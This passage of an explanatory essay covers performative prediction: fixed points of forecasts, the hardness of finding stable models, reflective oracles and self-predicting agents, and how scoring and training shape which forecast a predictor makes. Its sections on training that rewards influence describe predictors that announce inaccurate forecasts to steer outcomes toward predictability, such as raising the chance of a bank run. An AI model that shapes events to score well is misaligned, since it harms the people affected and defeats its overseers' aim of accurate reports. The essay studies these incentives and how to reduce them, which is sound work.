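Repeatedly retraining a model converges if the influence ratio Lβ/α is below 1. It can fail when the ratio equals 1, but that might only be a weakness of retraining. Anagnostides and colleagues asked whether any other method would do better.

They call a model ε-stable if, on the data it produces, no permitted change would reduce the average loss by more than ε, as estimated from the slope of the loss at the current model. They prove that finding such a model is PPAD-complete even when the ratio is at most 1 + ε/0.0147, or about 1 + 68ε. For an ε of 0.001, there are hard cases with a ratio of at most 1.068.

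The hard cases involve simple functions. The loss is half the squared error, and the response is affine, meaning that it consists of fixed amounts plus multiples of the forecasts. Without limits on the forecasts, we could find accurate forecasts by solving a set of linear equations. But each forecast has to stay between 0 and 1, and one that would go past a limit stops there, as the pollster's vote share did at 0% and 100%. To write down the right equations, we would have to know which forecasts end at 0, which at 1 and which in between. For 50 forecasts there are 3⁵⁰ combinations, or about 7 × 10²³.

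A second proof in the paper shows why a ratio close to 1 gives so little protection. Take any map T whose fixed points are hard to find, and mix it with the map that leaves every forecast unchanged:

g(x) = (1 − w)x + wT(x).

This is the formula for partial revision, but here it describes how the public responds. g and T have the same fixed points, because g(x) − x = w(T(x) − x). If T has Lipschitz constant L, then g has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 + w(L − 1), which approaches 1 as w approaches 0. Anyone who knows g(x) can work out T(x), so an evaluation of g is as informative as one of T. The 1989 lower bound therefore also applies to g, and any retraining method may need a number of deployments that grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

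The drawback of a small w is that it also shrinks errors. Suppose L is 10 and w is 0.01, so that g has a constant of at most 1.09. To find a forecast that T moves by no more than 0.1, we need one that g moves by no more than 0.001. But g never moves any probability by more than 0.01, so a forecaster who could accept an error of one percentage point could announce any forecast. When the constant is this close to 1, the computation is hard only if the forecaster needs much greater accuracy than that. Larger errors are hard to avoid only when the constant is further above 1.

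### Methods that work at 1 and slightly above

When the ratio is at most 1, there is a fast method that works even where retraining keeps cycling. Suppose forecast x leads to outcome T(x), and x* is an accurate forecast. Since T never increases distances, T(x) is at least as close to x* as x is. So x* must lie on T(x)'s side of the line (or plane) halfway between x and T(x). One evaluation therefore rules out everything on the other side, as the sign of the gap does in bisection. Repeating these cuts narrows the search quickly in any number of dimensions, without requiring a slice of the grid at each step. If the ratio is above 1, a cut may remove the accurate forecast.

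Anagnostides and colleagues show that a version of this method tolerates a tiny excess over 1. They also cite a 2025 algorithm by Jelena Diakonikolas that tolerates a larger excess but takes longer when ε is very small. In the table, D is the greatest distance between two permitted models.

| Influence ratio | Finding a model with an error of about ε |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | Retraining converges, but slowly if the ratio is close to 1 |
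| Exactly 1 | Retraining can fail, but cutting is fast |
| Up to 1 plus a multiple of ε⁴ | A version of cutting is still fast |
| Up to 1 + ε/D | Diakonikolas's method takes time polynomial in 1/ε |
| Up to about 1 + 68ε | PPAD-complete |

The results above measure the distance between two models as the square root of the summed squared differences in their parameters. If distance is instead the largest difference in any one parameter, finding a stable model can be hard even when a round of retraining always brings two different models closer together. Computing a stable model to extremely high precision is then at least as hard as a well-known problem about games of chance, for which nobody has found a fast algorithm.

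### Why Perdomo's predictors are easier to find

Perdomo's algorithm is efficient no matter how strongly the forecast influences the outcome. This is consistent with the hardness results because his randomised forecaster only has to pass chosen tests, and no single forecast has to equal the outcome it produces.

Anagnostides and colleagues use a similar relaxation within their own proof. They look for a probability distribution over forecasts x such that the average of

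(x − T(x)) · (x − x′)

is at most ε for every fixed alternative x′. A fast method exists for finding such a distribution. For a single probability, a forecaster who passes the two tests in the earlier K29 example has found one, because this average combines the plain error with the error weighted by the forecast.

If the ratio is at most 1, the average of the distribution is a nearly accurate forecast. When the influence is stronger, the average may not be. For the depositors who panic once the announced probability reaches 50%, forecasts of 10% and 90% are both accurate, so a coin toss between them passes every test. But their average is 50%, and announcing 50% leads to a 90% chance of a run.

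Perdomo's setting is also simpler because each student's forecast affects only that student. Each response map therefore involves only one number, whereas the hard maps require many forecasts that affect one another's outcomes.

### Looking for a particular fixed point

A forecaster might want an accurate forecast that also has some other property, such as predicting few bank runs. Finding one can be much harder than finding just any accurate forecast, because an accurate forecast with that property may not exist.

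Suppose a retailer has a list of possible sites for new shops, and some pairs of sites are too close together for both shops to survive. As with the two supermarket chains, each shop opens only if the forecast gives every nearby rival less than a 50% chance of opening. A predictor can easily find an accurate forecast by going through the sites in any order and predicting an opening at each one unless it has already predicted a rival nearby.

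The order matters, though. Suppose one central site competes with five outlying ones that don't compete with each other. Starting with the centre gives an accurate forecast in which one shop opens, while starting anywhere else gives one in which five open. Deciding whether some accurate forecast has at least a given number of openings is the maximum independent set problem, which is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network of rivalries.

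The difficulty remains even without the jump at 50%. Nash equilibria are fixed points of continuous maps, and Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel proved in 1989 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a two-player game has an equilibrium that gives the players at least a certain payoff. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm later proved similar results for many other properties. In Goldberg's example of a stag hunt, two hunters get 8 each if both hunt the stag and 1 each if both hunt hares, and both outcomes are equilibria. It is easy to list the equilibria and pick the better one when each hunter has only two choices, but the proofs concern games with so many choices that listing the equilibria is infeasible.

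Goldberg also describes stronger results for methods that follow a path from an easy game to the one of interest. Computing the particular equilibrium such a method reaches is PSPACE-complete, which most researchers believe is harder than NP-complete. The solution must be the end of the specific line the method follows, rather than the end of any line, as in End of the line.

### Forecasts for an actual public

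There is no evidence that depositors or voters respond to forecasts in the contorted way that the hardness proofs require. But some PPAD-complete problems look fairly natural. *Reducibility Among Fractional Stability Problems* (Kintali, Poplawski and colleagues, 2009) describes bloggers who each decide how much to write and how much to copy from blogs they like better, where nobody can copy more from a blog than its owner has written. Finding a stable arrangement is PPAD-complete in general but easy if the bloggers' preferences have a certain symmetry, so the difficulty of finding a self-consistent forecast depends heavily on what the forecaster knows about the structure of the response.

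The most useful structure for bank runs is a pure bandwagon response, in which a higher forecast for one bank never makes a run on any bank less likely. Suppose a newspaper covers 100 such banks. It starts with a forecast of 0% for each, and repeatedly replaces every forecast with its model's probability of a run given the current forecasts, rounded down to a whole percentage. The forecasts can then only rise. Each round before the last raises at least one forecast by at least a point, and each forecast can rise by at most 100 points in total, so the process stops after about 10,000 rounds at most. Every forecast is then within one percentage point of the model's probability of a run given those forecasts.

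Each of these forecasts is at or below its value in the lowest exactly self-consistent set. Starting at 100% and rounding up gives a corresponding set of high forecasts. So when the response is a pure bandwagon, the newspaper can quickly find nearly accurate forecasts at either extreme, but it may still struggle to find one in between that has a particular property.

All of this assumes a model that gives the right probabilities. A newspaper without one has to print a forecast and count how many banks have runs, so the number of banks limits it long before computing power does. Even for the simple map with three accurate forecasts, it would need about 3,000 banks to tell reliably that 12% is too high, and about 11,000 to tell that 11% is too high. Each further halving of the error roughly quadruples the number. Reaching an accuracy of one part in a million, which takes a computer with the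 model 20 evaluations, would require about a trillion banks.

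## Programs that query a predictor about themselves

A predictor's audience can also be a computer program. Suppose a program queries a predictor about whether the program will output 0 or 1, and then outputs the opposite of the answer. Either answer will be wrong. The program can refer to itself in the query because Kleene's second recursion theorem lets programmers write programs that have access to their own code.

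No predictor that always gives a definite answer can be right about every program that can query it. The proof is what logicians call a diagonal argument. For any such predictor, someone can write a program that asks the predictor what the program will do and then does the opposite.

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) considers Matching Pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails, and the first wins if the choices match while the second wins if they differ. Moriarty and Holmes play the same game when they choose railway stations. If each player is a program that tries to predict the other by running its code, each run starts another run inside it, and neither program finishes. More computing power doesn't solve this problem. Neither does a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reveals whether any ordinary program will ever stop, because it can't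 in general predict programs that use the oracle.

### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein and colleagues propose a predictor that may answer some queries at random. In computer science, an oracle is a black box that programs can query, and it needn't be something anyone could build. This one takes a program M and a fraction p, and answers whether M outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. M may toss coins and query the same oracle, including about itself. The oracle is reflective if it follows three rules for every M that is certain to output 0 or 1:

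- If the probability is greater than p, the answer is yes.
- If the probability is less than p, the answer is no.
- If the probability is exactly p, the answer may be yes, no or a random choice between them, with any odds.

Each query gets a fresh answer, independent of earlier ones, but the odds for a given query never change.

Two programs each query the oracle about whether their own output will be 1 with probability greater than 0.5. The copying program outputs 1 after a yes and 0 after a no, and the opposite program does the reverse. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, the copying program outputs 1 with probability q and the opposite program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

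| Probability of a yes, q | Opposite program outputs 1 | Do the rules allow it? | Copying program outputs 1 | Do the rules allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | No | 0% | Yes |
| 0.25 | 75% | No | 25% | No |
| 0.5 | 50% | Yes | 50% | Yes |
| 0.75 | 25% | No | 75% | No |
| 1 | 0% | No | 100% | Yes |

For the opposite program, any q below 0.5 makes an output of 1 more likely than not, so the rules require the oracle to answer yes with certainty, which contradicts q being below 0.5. Any q above 0.5 likewise contradicts the rules, which would then require a certain no. So q must be 0.5 for every reflective oracle, and the program outputs 1 half the time.

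The copying program is consistent when its probability of outputting 1 is 0, 0.5 or 1. Two forecasts were accurate for the depositors who panic when the announced probability of a run reaches 50%, but the copying program has a third possibility between its other two because the oracle can answer randomly. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that we can fix an oracle's answers to some queries in advance and still make it reflective on all the others. The copying program makes only one query, so we can fix that answer at any of the three consistent values. One reflective oracle then makes the program always output 1, another makes it always output 0, and a third makes it output each half the time.

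### Why random answers avoid the contradiction

In the earlier example of an event that happens only if the announced probability is below 0.5, no forecast was accurate because the audience could see exactly which side of 0.5 the forecast was on. A program that queries a reflective oracle can't always determine this. It can estimate its own probability as closely as necessary by bisection, starting with p = 0.5 and then trying 0.25 or 0.75. But for the opposite program the first answer is random, so the later answers bring the estimate towards the correct value of 0.5 from a random side.

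A program might also be designed to expose the randomness by querying twice. Suppose it outputs 1 only if both answers are no, which has probability (1 − q)². As before, this must equal exactly 0.5, so q is 1 − √0.5, or about 29.3%. The oracle can still be consistent, but the value of q it needs depends on the program.

The oracle can give the opposite program either answer without making a mistake, because a probability of exactly 50% is both at least 50% and at most 50%. But this is the probability before the oracle answers, and anyone who sees a yes knows that the program will output 0. The forecaster who tossed a coin to choose between 49% and 51% had the same weakness, so a reflective oracle doesn't supply the accurate public forecast that was missing in that case.

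### The existence proof

To prove that a reflective oracle exists, Fallenstein and colleagues imagine two infinitely long tables. One lists the probability of a yes for every query, and the other lists the probability that each program outputs 1. Given any pair of tables, the proof defines a set of new pairs:

- The new table of answers must follow the oracle's three rules, using the program probabilities in the old table.
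- The new table of programs comes from running each program for one step. If that step is a coin toss, the program's new probability is the average of the old probabilities for the two states it could lead to. If the step is a query, the average uses the old odds of a yes. If the program stops, its probability is 1 or 0, depending on its output.

A pair that belongs to its own set gives a reflective oracle, and an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem shows that such a pair exists. The sets are convex because the oracle may use any odds when a probability is exactly p. If it could not randomize in that case, the opposite program would have no consistent answer. The graph is closed because answers that are correct along a sequence of tables stay correct in the limit. When a sequence of tables approaches one in which a program's probability is above p, that probability is above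 p in every table from some point on, so the answers from there are all yes, and so is their limit.

The proof also covers programs that may run forever. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and never stops with probability 0.2. The oracle must answer yes for p below 0.3 and no for p above 0.5. Between those values its answers are only partly constrained, so it can in effect assign the remaining 0.2 to either output.

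### Nash equilibria from oracle answers

Reflective oracles can also help programs make decisions. Suppose a program must choose between actions 0 and 1, whose payoffs u₀ and u₁ lie between 0 and 1. Fallenstein and colleagues define a second program that computes both payoffs and outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2. On average, this probability is above 0.5 exactly when action 1 is better. The first program queries the oracle about whether the second outputs 1 with probability above 0.5, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes. If the actions are equally good, the answer may be random, which doesn't affect the average payoff.

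Working out the payoffs may involve running other decision-makers of the same kind. This does not cause an endless loop, because each one makes a single query and stops.

The two supermarket chains are considering a town that can support one shop. A chain gets 1 if it opens alone, 0 if both open, and 0.5 if it stays out. If the rival opens with probability s, opening is worth 1 − s on average, so the second program outputs 1 with probability 0.75 − s/2. The oracle must answer yes if s is below 0.5 and no if s is above 0.5. The consistent results are that only the first chain opens, only the second opens, or each opens with probability 0.5.

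These are the game's three Nash equilibria. Fallenstein and colleagues prove in general that the programs' choices form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle follows its rules on the queries that the programs make. For every equilibrium, there is a reflective oracle that produces it. Players don't need the special ability to randomise that standard game theory requires, because the oracle provides any randomness.

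### Approximating the oracle

The existence proof gives no method for finding a reflective oracle. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) proves that at least one is limit-computable. A program can print estimates of each answer's probability that converge to the right value, but nobody can tell in general how close the latest estimate is.

Their method is a search with backtracking. It numbers all possible queries. In round k, a candidate oracle assigns probabilities to the first k queries, in steps of 1/2ᵏ. The search runs the programs in those queries for k steps and rejects the candidate if the outputs already show that it breaks the rules. Otherwise, it extends the candidate to one more query with finer steps. If no extension works, it goes back and tries another candidate. The search never runs out of candidates, because a reflective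 oracle exists. Each round has only finitely many candidates, so the search revises its choice for each round only finitely often.

Suppose the opposite program waits a million steps before making its query. The search may keep a wrong answer about that program for the first million rounds, because the program hasn't yet produced output that contradicts the answer. Since programs can wait for any length of time, no fixed number of rounds is enough for all of them.

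No reflective oracle is computable in the ordinary sense, meaning that no program can calculate the odds of its answers to any chosen accuracy. If one were computable, a program could calculate the odds of the oracle's answer about the program itself, without making a query, and do the opposite of the likelier answer. The program would use no randomness, so the oracle would have to give a definite answer about it, and that answer would be wrong. Leike and colleagues use a similar argument to show that a reflective oracle can't serve as a halting oracle.

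### Players who learn about one another

Leike and colleagues wanted to use reflective oracles on an old problem about learning in games. A Bayesian player starts with a list of strategies the other players might be using, gives each a probability, and updates these probabilities as the game goes on. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that in a game repeated forever, such players come to play an approximate Nash equilibrium if each initially gives some probability to the others' actual strategies. They called this condition a grain of truth.

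The condition is hard to satisfy because the best response to a list of strategies is often not on the list. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. For the repeated game, Leike and colleagues consider a list of strategies that cooperate until a set round, or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. The best response to any mixture of these is also on the list. But if we add tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer on the list.

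The list of all strategies that programs can carry out with a reflective oracle doesn't have this defect. It includes every computable strategy. It also includes best responses to mixtures of strategies on the list, because a program can use the oracle to compare actions. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shares two authors with the 2016 paper. It concedes that the earlier work hadn't fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem, supplies a proof, and extends the oracle from two possible outputs to any finite number.

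Players who don't know what game they are playing may still never learn to play well. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two Bayesian players play Matching Pennies repeatedly without knowing the rules. The first plays heads, heads, tails over and over, and the second always plays heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds, although it could win them all by always playing heads. The second could win every round by repeating tails, tails, heads. Neither tries anything else, because each started out nearly certain that if it deviated, it would get nothing forever.

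Thompson sampling avoids this trap. From time to time, a player picks one hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, and acts as if it were true, so the player eventually tests the alternatives. Leike and colleagues prove that, in any computable game, the probability that such players' strategies are close to best responses approaches 1.

### The reflective universal inductor

A reflective oracle answers queries about one program at a time. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) instead build a single predictor whose oracle answers queries about the predictor's own forecasts. The predictor receives an agent's past actions and observations, written in binary, and gives the probability of the next bit. That bit may be part of an observation or of the agent's next action, so the agent predicts itself as well as its surroundings.

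The predictor ρ is a weighted average over programs:

ρ(h) = Σ w(M) λ(M, h).

Here λ(M, h) is the probability that program M produces the history h, and w(M) is the program's initial weight. In the main version, programs with shorter descriptions get more weight. After h, the next bit is b with probability ρ(hb)/ρ(h). This is close to Solomonoff induction, a theoretical ideal of prediction, except that the programs in the average can query an oracle about whether a certain bit's probability under ρ is greater than p. If the oracle correctly follows the same three rules as before, ρ is a reflective universal inductor.

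The definition is circular because the forecasts depend on the programs, the programs on the oracle's answers, and the answers on the forecasts. Meulemans and colleagues again use the infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem to prove that a consistent solution exists. They also prove that if one of these programs generates the history, the inductor's forecasts almost surely converge to the true probabilities.

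Unlike a reflective oracle, the inductor may be wrong about a program until it has received enough of the program's output. Suppose one program in the average always outputs whichever bit is less likely according to the oracle, while the others together assign a 70% probability to a 1. The table shows what happens if that first program generates the bits.

| Weight of the opposite program | Forecast probability of a 1 | Actual probability of a 1 |
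|---|---|---|
| 20% | 56% | 0% |
| 45% | 50% | 26% |
| 90% | 50% | 48% |

At 20%, the program's weight is too small to bring the forecast probability of a 1 down to 50%, so the oracle always answers that a 1 is more likely and the program outputs 0. Each 0 increases the program's weight. Once the weight is large enough, the oracle's random answers keep the forecast at exactly 50%, and the actual probability of a 1 approaches 50% as the weight grows.

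One advantage of the inductor over reflective oracles is that programs that never produce another bit contribute nothing to its forecast, whereas a reflective oracle can assign their missing probability arbitrarily. But all agents that use the inductor must have the same initial weights, and each program must set a limit on its queries before making any, which rules out exact planning over an unlimited future.

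Predicting actions and surroundings together also changes how agents choose. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, an agent can treat its own cooperation as evidence that the copy will cooperate, and so prefer to cooperate, whereas both would defect at a Nash equilibrium. Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to use one's own choice as evidence this way.

An agent's forecast of its own behaviour can also be self-fulfilling. In an example from Meulemans and colleagues, an agent repeatedly chooses "up" or "down". As long as it has only ever chosen "up", it gets a reward of, say, 0.5 each time. From its first "down" onwards, it gets 1 for each "down" that directly follows another "down", and nothing otherwise. If each reward counts for 90% as much as one a step earlier, the weighted average reward is 0.9 for always choosing "down" and 0.5 for always choosing "up".

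Now suppose the agent compares only the options for its next action and relies on its self-prediction for everything after that. If it predicts that it will go back to "up", a single "down" earns nothing now or later, so it chooses "up". Its prediction is correct every time, and it never gets the larger reward. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent that plans any fixed number of steps ahead can get stuck like this for some initial weights. Agents that keep increasing the number of steps and the precision of their calculations eventually escape.

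### Agreeing on an oracle and computing its answers

Wyeth and colleagues describe the oracle as selecting "a commonly-known fixed point", but the oracle's definition doesn't determine which one. Suppose the supermarket chains consult different oracles. Under the first chain's oracle, only the first chain opens, and under the second chain's oracle, only the second opens. Both oracles are reflective, but both chains open and get nothing. The programs therefore reach an equilibrium only because they already share an oracle. The backtracking search settles on one oracle, but the order in which it tries candidates determines which one, and therefore how the copying program behaves.

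Meulemans and colleagues leave open whether a given set of initial weights allows only one reflective universal inductor. Some weights clearly allow more than one. Suppose 90% of the weight goes to a program that queries the oracle about whether the first bit is more likely than not to be 1, then outputs 1 for yes and 0 for no. The forecast for a 1 is then at least 90% if the oracle answers yes and at most 10% if it answers no, so either answer is consistent with the forecast it produces.

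Leike and colleagues call their results "purely theoretical", although they hope the approximations will lead to practical methods. For a limited set of programs, an exact calculation is already possible in principle. Suppose there are n queries, and the programs in them make at most B queries each, all from the same set. Fallenstein and colleagues turn the set of queries into a game with n(2B + 1) players, each with two actions, and any Nash equilibrium of the game gives a consistent set of answers. The opposite program needs only three players. A set of 100 queries whose programs make up to ten queries each needs 2,100 players, and calculating their payoffs means considering up to 1,024 combinations of answers for each program. Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, so the calculation may be infeasible for large sets of queries.

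## What decides which accurate forecast gets made

If several forecasts are self-consistent, as 10%, 60% and 90% are for the bank, accuracy alone can't explain why a forecaster makes one rather than another. A forecaster could choose among them deliberately, but more often its starting point, the available data and its training determine which one it makes.

### The first forecast

Under plain revision, a newspaper that first prints 59% ends at 10%, and one that first prints 61% ends at 90%. A natural first forecast is the baseline, because the newspaper could observe it before publishing any forecasts. With a baseline of 20%, its forecasts fall to 10%. But if it starts publishing during a financial crisis, when 65% of such banks would suffer runs even without a forecast, its forecasts climb to 90%. If depositors keep responding to forecasts in the same way, the forecasts stay at 90% after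 the crisis ends.

*Approximate Regions of Attraction in Learning with Decision-Dependent Distributions* (2021) studies the same problem for machine-learning models with several equilibria, and predicts that the starting model will significantly affect the outcome in many real situations. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes retraining as starting from an arbitrary model. This is harmless if retraining leads to the same stable model from every starting point, but if there are several stable models, the arbitrary choice can determine which one retraining reaches.

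The starting point matters less if part of the outcome doesn't depend on the forecast. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives the example of a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and promotes the videos with high predictions. The watch time is s + βp, where s reflects the video's quality, p is the prediction and β measures the effect of promotion. If β is between −1 and 1, retraining leads to the same prediction regardless of the starting point. For a larger β, Hardt adds a penalty δ on large predictions, and retraining then converges from any start to s/(1 + δ − β), as long as δ is greater than β − 1.

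Like the pollster's penalty, this one makes the predictions inaccurate. If s is 1 minute, β is 2 and δ is 4, the platform settles on a prediction of 20 seconds, and people watch for 100 seconds. The only accurate prediction would be an impossible minus one minute. If β is the same for every video, the platform still ranks videos by quality, which may be all it needs. But Hardt's response is a straight line, so it never has exactly two or three accurate forecasts, and his result doesn't show which accurate forecast a bank forecaster would reach.

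### Records of past outcomes

A predictor trained on past data learns what happened after the forecasts that people heard. In the earlier example, one newspaper always announces 10% and the other always announces 90%, each for a hundred banks. A model trained on either newspaper's records will forecast about the same number that newspaper announced. The records don't show that another forecast would also have been accurate, because the newspaper never announced a different one.

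If the model is trained on both sets of records, without data on which newspaper covered which bank, it forecasts the average rate of runs across them. With equal numbers of banks in each set, that forecast is 50%. It leads to a 47.6% probability of a run, and retraining on the new results brings the forecast down to 10%. If more than 62.5% of the records come from the second newspaper, the average is above 60% and retraining brings the forecast to 90%. The mix of records therefore determines the final forecast, even if the developer just used whatever was available.

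A model trained on its own output can stay where it started indefinitely. Hardt considers a language model for which a fraction λ of each new training set is the model's own text and the rest comes from a fixed source of real text. Each round multiplies the model's difference from the real source by λ, as if the response map were a straight line with slope λ. If 90% of the text is generated, the difference falls to about 1% of its initial size after 44 rounds. If all of it is generated, the difference doesn't shrink.

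Forgetting is much slower if the developer keeps all the old text and adds to it. When a tenth of each addition is real, Hardt's formula implies that shrinking the difference tenfold takes about ten billion times as many rounds.

*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) analyses models that learn only which symbol tends to follow which. Suppose 70% of texts consist entirely of the letter A and 30% entirely of the letter B. The model learns to follow A with A and B with B. If it starts new texts with the two letters in the same proportions, it reproduces the 70–30 split, and the same holds for any other split.

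The same data don't always lead to the same fixed point, though. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) examines whether language models get stuck repeating a single token (a word, part of a word or symbol). Two families of models trained on the same text differed consistently in whether they got stuck, across a tenfold range of sizes. This shows that features other than training text and size can determine a model's fixed points, although repeating a token is very different from forecasting a bank run.

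### Training that holds the outcome fixed

The training method determines whether a predictor has an incentive to favour one accurate forecast over another. In work that became part of Oesterheld and colleagues' paper, Treutlein and Hudson analyse methods that improve the forecast while treating the outcome it predicts as fixed.

Suppose the newspaper announces p and the real probability of a run is then q = f(p). The quadratic score rewards a forecast according to how much probability it gave to what happened. Its expected value is

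S(p, q) = 2pq + 2(1 − p)(1 − q) − p² − (1 − p)².

A training program uses the slope, or gradient, of this score to improve the forecast. A stop-gradient makes the program treat q as a constant when calculating the slope, even though q depends on p. The slope is then proportional to q − p, as in repeated gradient descent. It is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so the calculation gives no reason to prefer one of these forecasts over the others.

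Repeated retraining and ordinary online training also hold the outcome fixed. In online training, a model makes a forecast, sees whether the event happens and adjusts the forecast towards the result. Stuart Armstrong's "backwards-facing oracle", proposed in 2018, instead adjusts its forecast to fit all past outcomes. Treutlein and Hudson prove that if the oracle's forecasts converge to a value strictly between 0 and 1, that value is self-consistent, given a continuous response and a suitable scoring rule.

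A forecaster's regret is how much more it would have scored by reporting the event's real probability once each forecast had been announced. Under mild conditions, average regret shrinks to zero exactly when the average forecasting error does. A newspaper could meet this standard while switching back and forth between forecasts of 10% and 90%.

A model trained only on historical data can't improve its training score by influencing events, because those events have already happened. *Conditioning Predictive Models* similarly assumes that a predictor makes each forecast as accurate as it can, without choosing early forecasts to make later ones easier. Once people react to its forecasts, such a model may have to predict the effects of the forecast it is about to make.

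Treutlein and Hudson describe this as a game between two parts of the model. One part matches the forecast to the expected outcome, while the other updates the expected outcome to fit the forecast. The only equilibria are self-consistent forecasts, and which one the model reaches depends on how it learned to reason. They caution that in new situations a trained model may pursue a different objective from the one its training rewarded.

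### Training that rewards influence

If the program lets q change with p, the slope of the score becomes proportional to

f(p) − p + (p − 0.5)f′(p),

where f′(p) is the slope of the response map. The first part rewards accuracy. The second rewards making the event easier to predict. When the map rises, it favours moving forecasts above 50% up and forecasts below 50% down.

At a self-consistent forecast, the expected score is p² + (1 − p)², which is lowest at 50% and rises towards 0% and 100%. The table gives the expected score for the bank's three accurate forecasts and for three others.

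| Announced probability of a run | Real probability | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.838 |
| 3.1% | 8.2% | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

Forecasts of 10% and 90% earn the same score, although a bank run is fairly unlikely with the first and likely with the second. If the highest accurate forecast were 95%, it would score 0.905 and beat the forecast of 10%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under every strictly proper scoring rule, the expected score of an accurate forecast is a convex function of p. An accurate forecast that lies between two others therefore never scores best.

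An inaccurate forecast gets the highest score in the table. By announcing that a run is certain, the newspaper raises the probability of a run to 94.6%, and the gain in predictability outweighs the error of 5.4 points. The logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models, penalizes false certainty more severely. Under that score, the best forecast to announce is about 97%, which makes the actual probability of a run about 94%.

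Such errors are typical. The first part of the slope is zero at any accurate forecast. If an accurate forecast strictly between 0 and 1 maximizes the score, the second part must be zero too, which happens only if the forecast is exactly 50% or the response map is flat at that point. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this has probability zero for smooth response maps drawn at random from a broad class.

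The error can be small when the forecast has little influence on the outcome. With the quadratic score, the best announcement misses the real probability by at most L times the announcement's distance from 50%, or at most 5 percentage points if L is 0.1. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random linear response maps with five possible outcomes. The Euclidean distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.10.

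### Scoring rules that keep the error small

For an event with two outcomes, a designer who knows a limit on L can choose a scoring rule that makes the error as small as desired. Oesterheld and colleagues use rules in which the penalty for a given error grows exponentially with the forecast. To keep the error within one percentage point when L is 1, such a rule can penalize a small mistake near 67% about 17 million times as much as the same mistake near 50%. They prove that every rule with this guarantee has similarly uneven penalties, and that for three or more outcomes no rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

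Even an exponential rule ranks the accurate forecasts, and it gives the highest one the best score. For the bank, the wording of the question determines which forecast the predictor makes, both with the real map, where L is about 1.25, and if L were 1. Under the rule just described, a predictor that maximises its score announces a 91.5% chance of a run when asked whether there will be one, but a 90.6% chance of avoiding a run when asked whether the bank will avoid one. Each answer is within a percentage point of the actual probability once it is announced.

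### How a reward for influence can return

Treutlein and Hudson point out that developers can unintentionally reward influence. A policy-gradient method tries slightly different forecasts at random and makes the ones that score well more likely. Suppose the newspaper's usual forecast is 90% and the method tries 88%, which has an expected score of 0.799, and 92%, which has an expected score of 0.840. It then raises the forecast. A method that holds the outcome fixed would leave the forecast near 90%, because the real probability is 88.7% after an announcement of 88% and 91.2% after one of 92%. A model that learns the average score of every possible announcement and picks the one with the highest also maximises its score through its influence.

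The reward can also affect which forecast gets made when a developer chooses between training methods. Suppose each method holds the outcome fixed, but the developer keeps the one whose predictor has the best record. If two predictors settled on accurate forecasts, one of 10% and the other of 95%, the developer would keep the second, although neither training run had ranked the two forecasts.

Dividing the influence among many forecasters reduces this incentive. In Treutlein and Hudson's model of a prediction market, the published probability is the average of the traders' forecasts, weighted by their capital. A trader with 1% of the capital gains little by trying to move that average. If the slope of the response map is 1 and the market uses the quadratic score, that trader's forecast at equilibrium is within half a percentage point of the real probability. A market made up only of small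 traders therefore settles close to an accurate forecast, but in the bank example it could be any of the three accurate forecasts.

*Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (2022) draws a similar distinction for competing firms. Performatively stable equilibria are the natural result when firms simply retrain their models, and Nash equilibria when firms account for their own influence on the data.

### Search procedures and random seeds

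A forecaster with a model of the response to its forecasts can search for an accurate forecast before announcing one, and different search methods find different accurate forecasts. Newton's method, a standard way to solve equations, treats the gap f(p) − p as a straight line with its current slope and jumps to where that line reaches zero. The table compares it with plain revision and with a search that takes small steps to raise the expected score, accounting for the forecast's influence on the outcome.

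| First forecast | Plain revision | Newton's method | Raising the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 10% | 3.1% |
| 35% | 10% | 90% | 3.1% |
| 55% | 10% | 60% | 100% |
| 70% | 90% | 60% | 100% |

From 35%, Newton's method jumps over 60% to 90%, because the gap at 35% is large and its slope is close to zero. From other starting points it can easily reach 60%, which plain revision never does. A programmer might choose Newton's method only for its speed and so change the forecast from a fairly safe bank to a bank run.

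Training a neural network usually starts from random weights and takes the data in a random order, so the random seed, the number that generates these choices, can affect the result. *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility* (2025) maps the starting weights of small networks to where their training ends, and finds that the basins have a fractal geometry. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) finds that small changes strongly affect training when a network starts from random weights, but affect it less when the network already has some training.

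Both papers study ordinary training, in which forecasts don't change the data. Two networks with different weights can make the same forecast, so sensitivity in the weights needn't affect which accurate forecast a newspaper prints. In the bank example, the seed matters if changing it moves the first forecast across 60%. If first forecasts were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, plain revision would lead to a forecast of 10% for 60% of seeds and 90% for the rest. If prior training put all the first forecasts near the 20% baseline, every seed would lead to 10%.

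### Whether the audience believes the forecast

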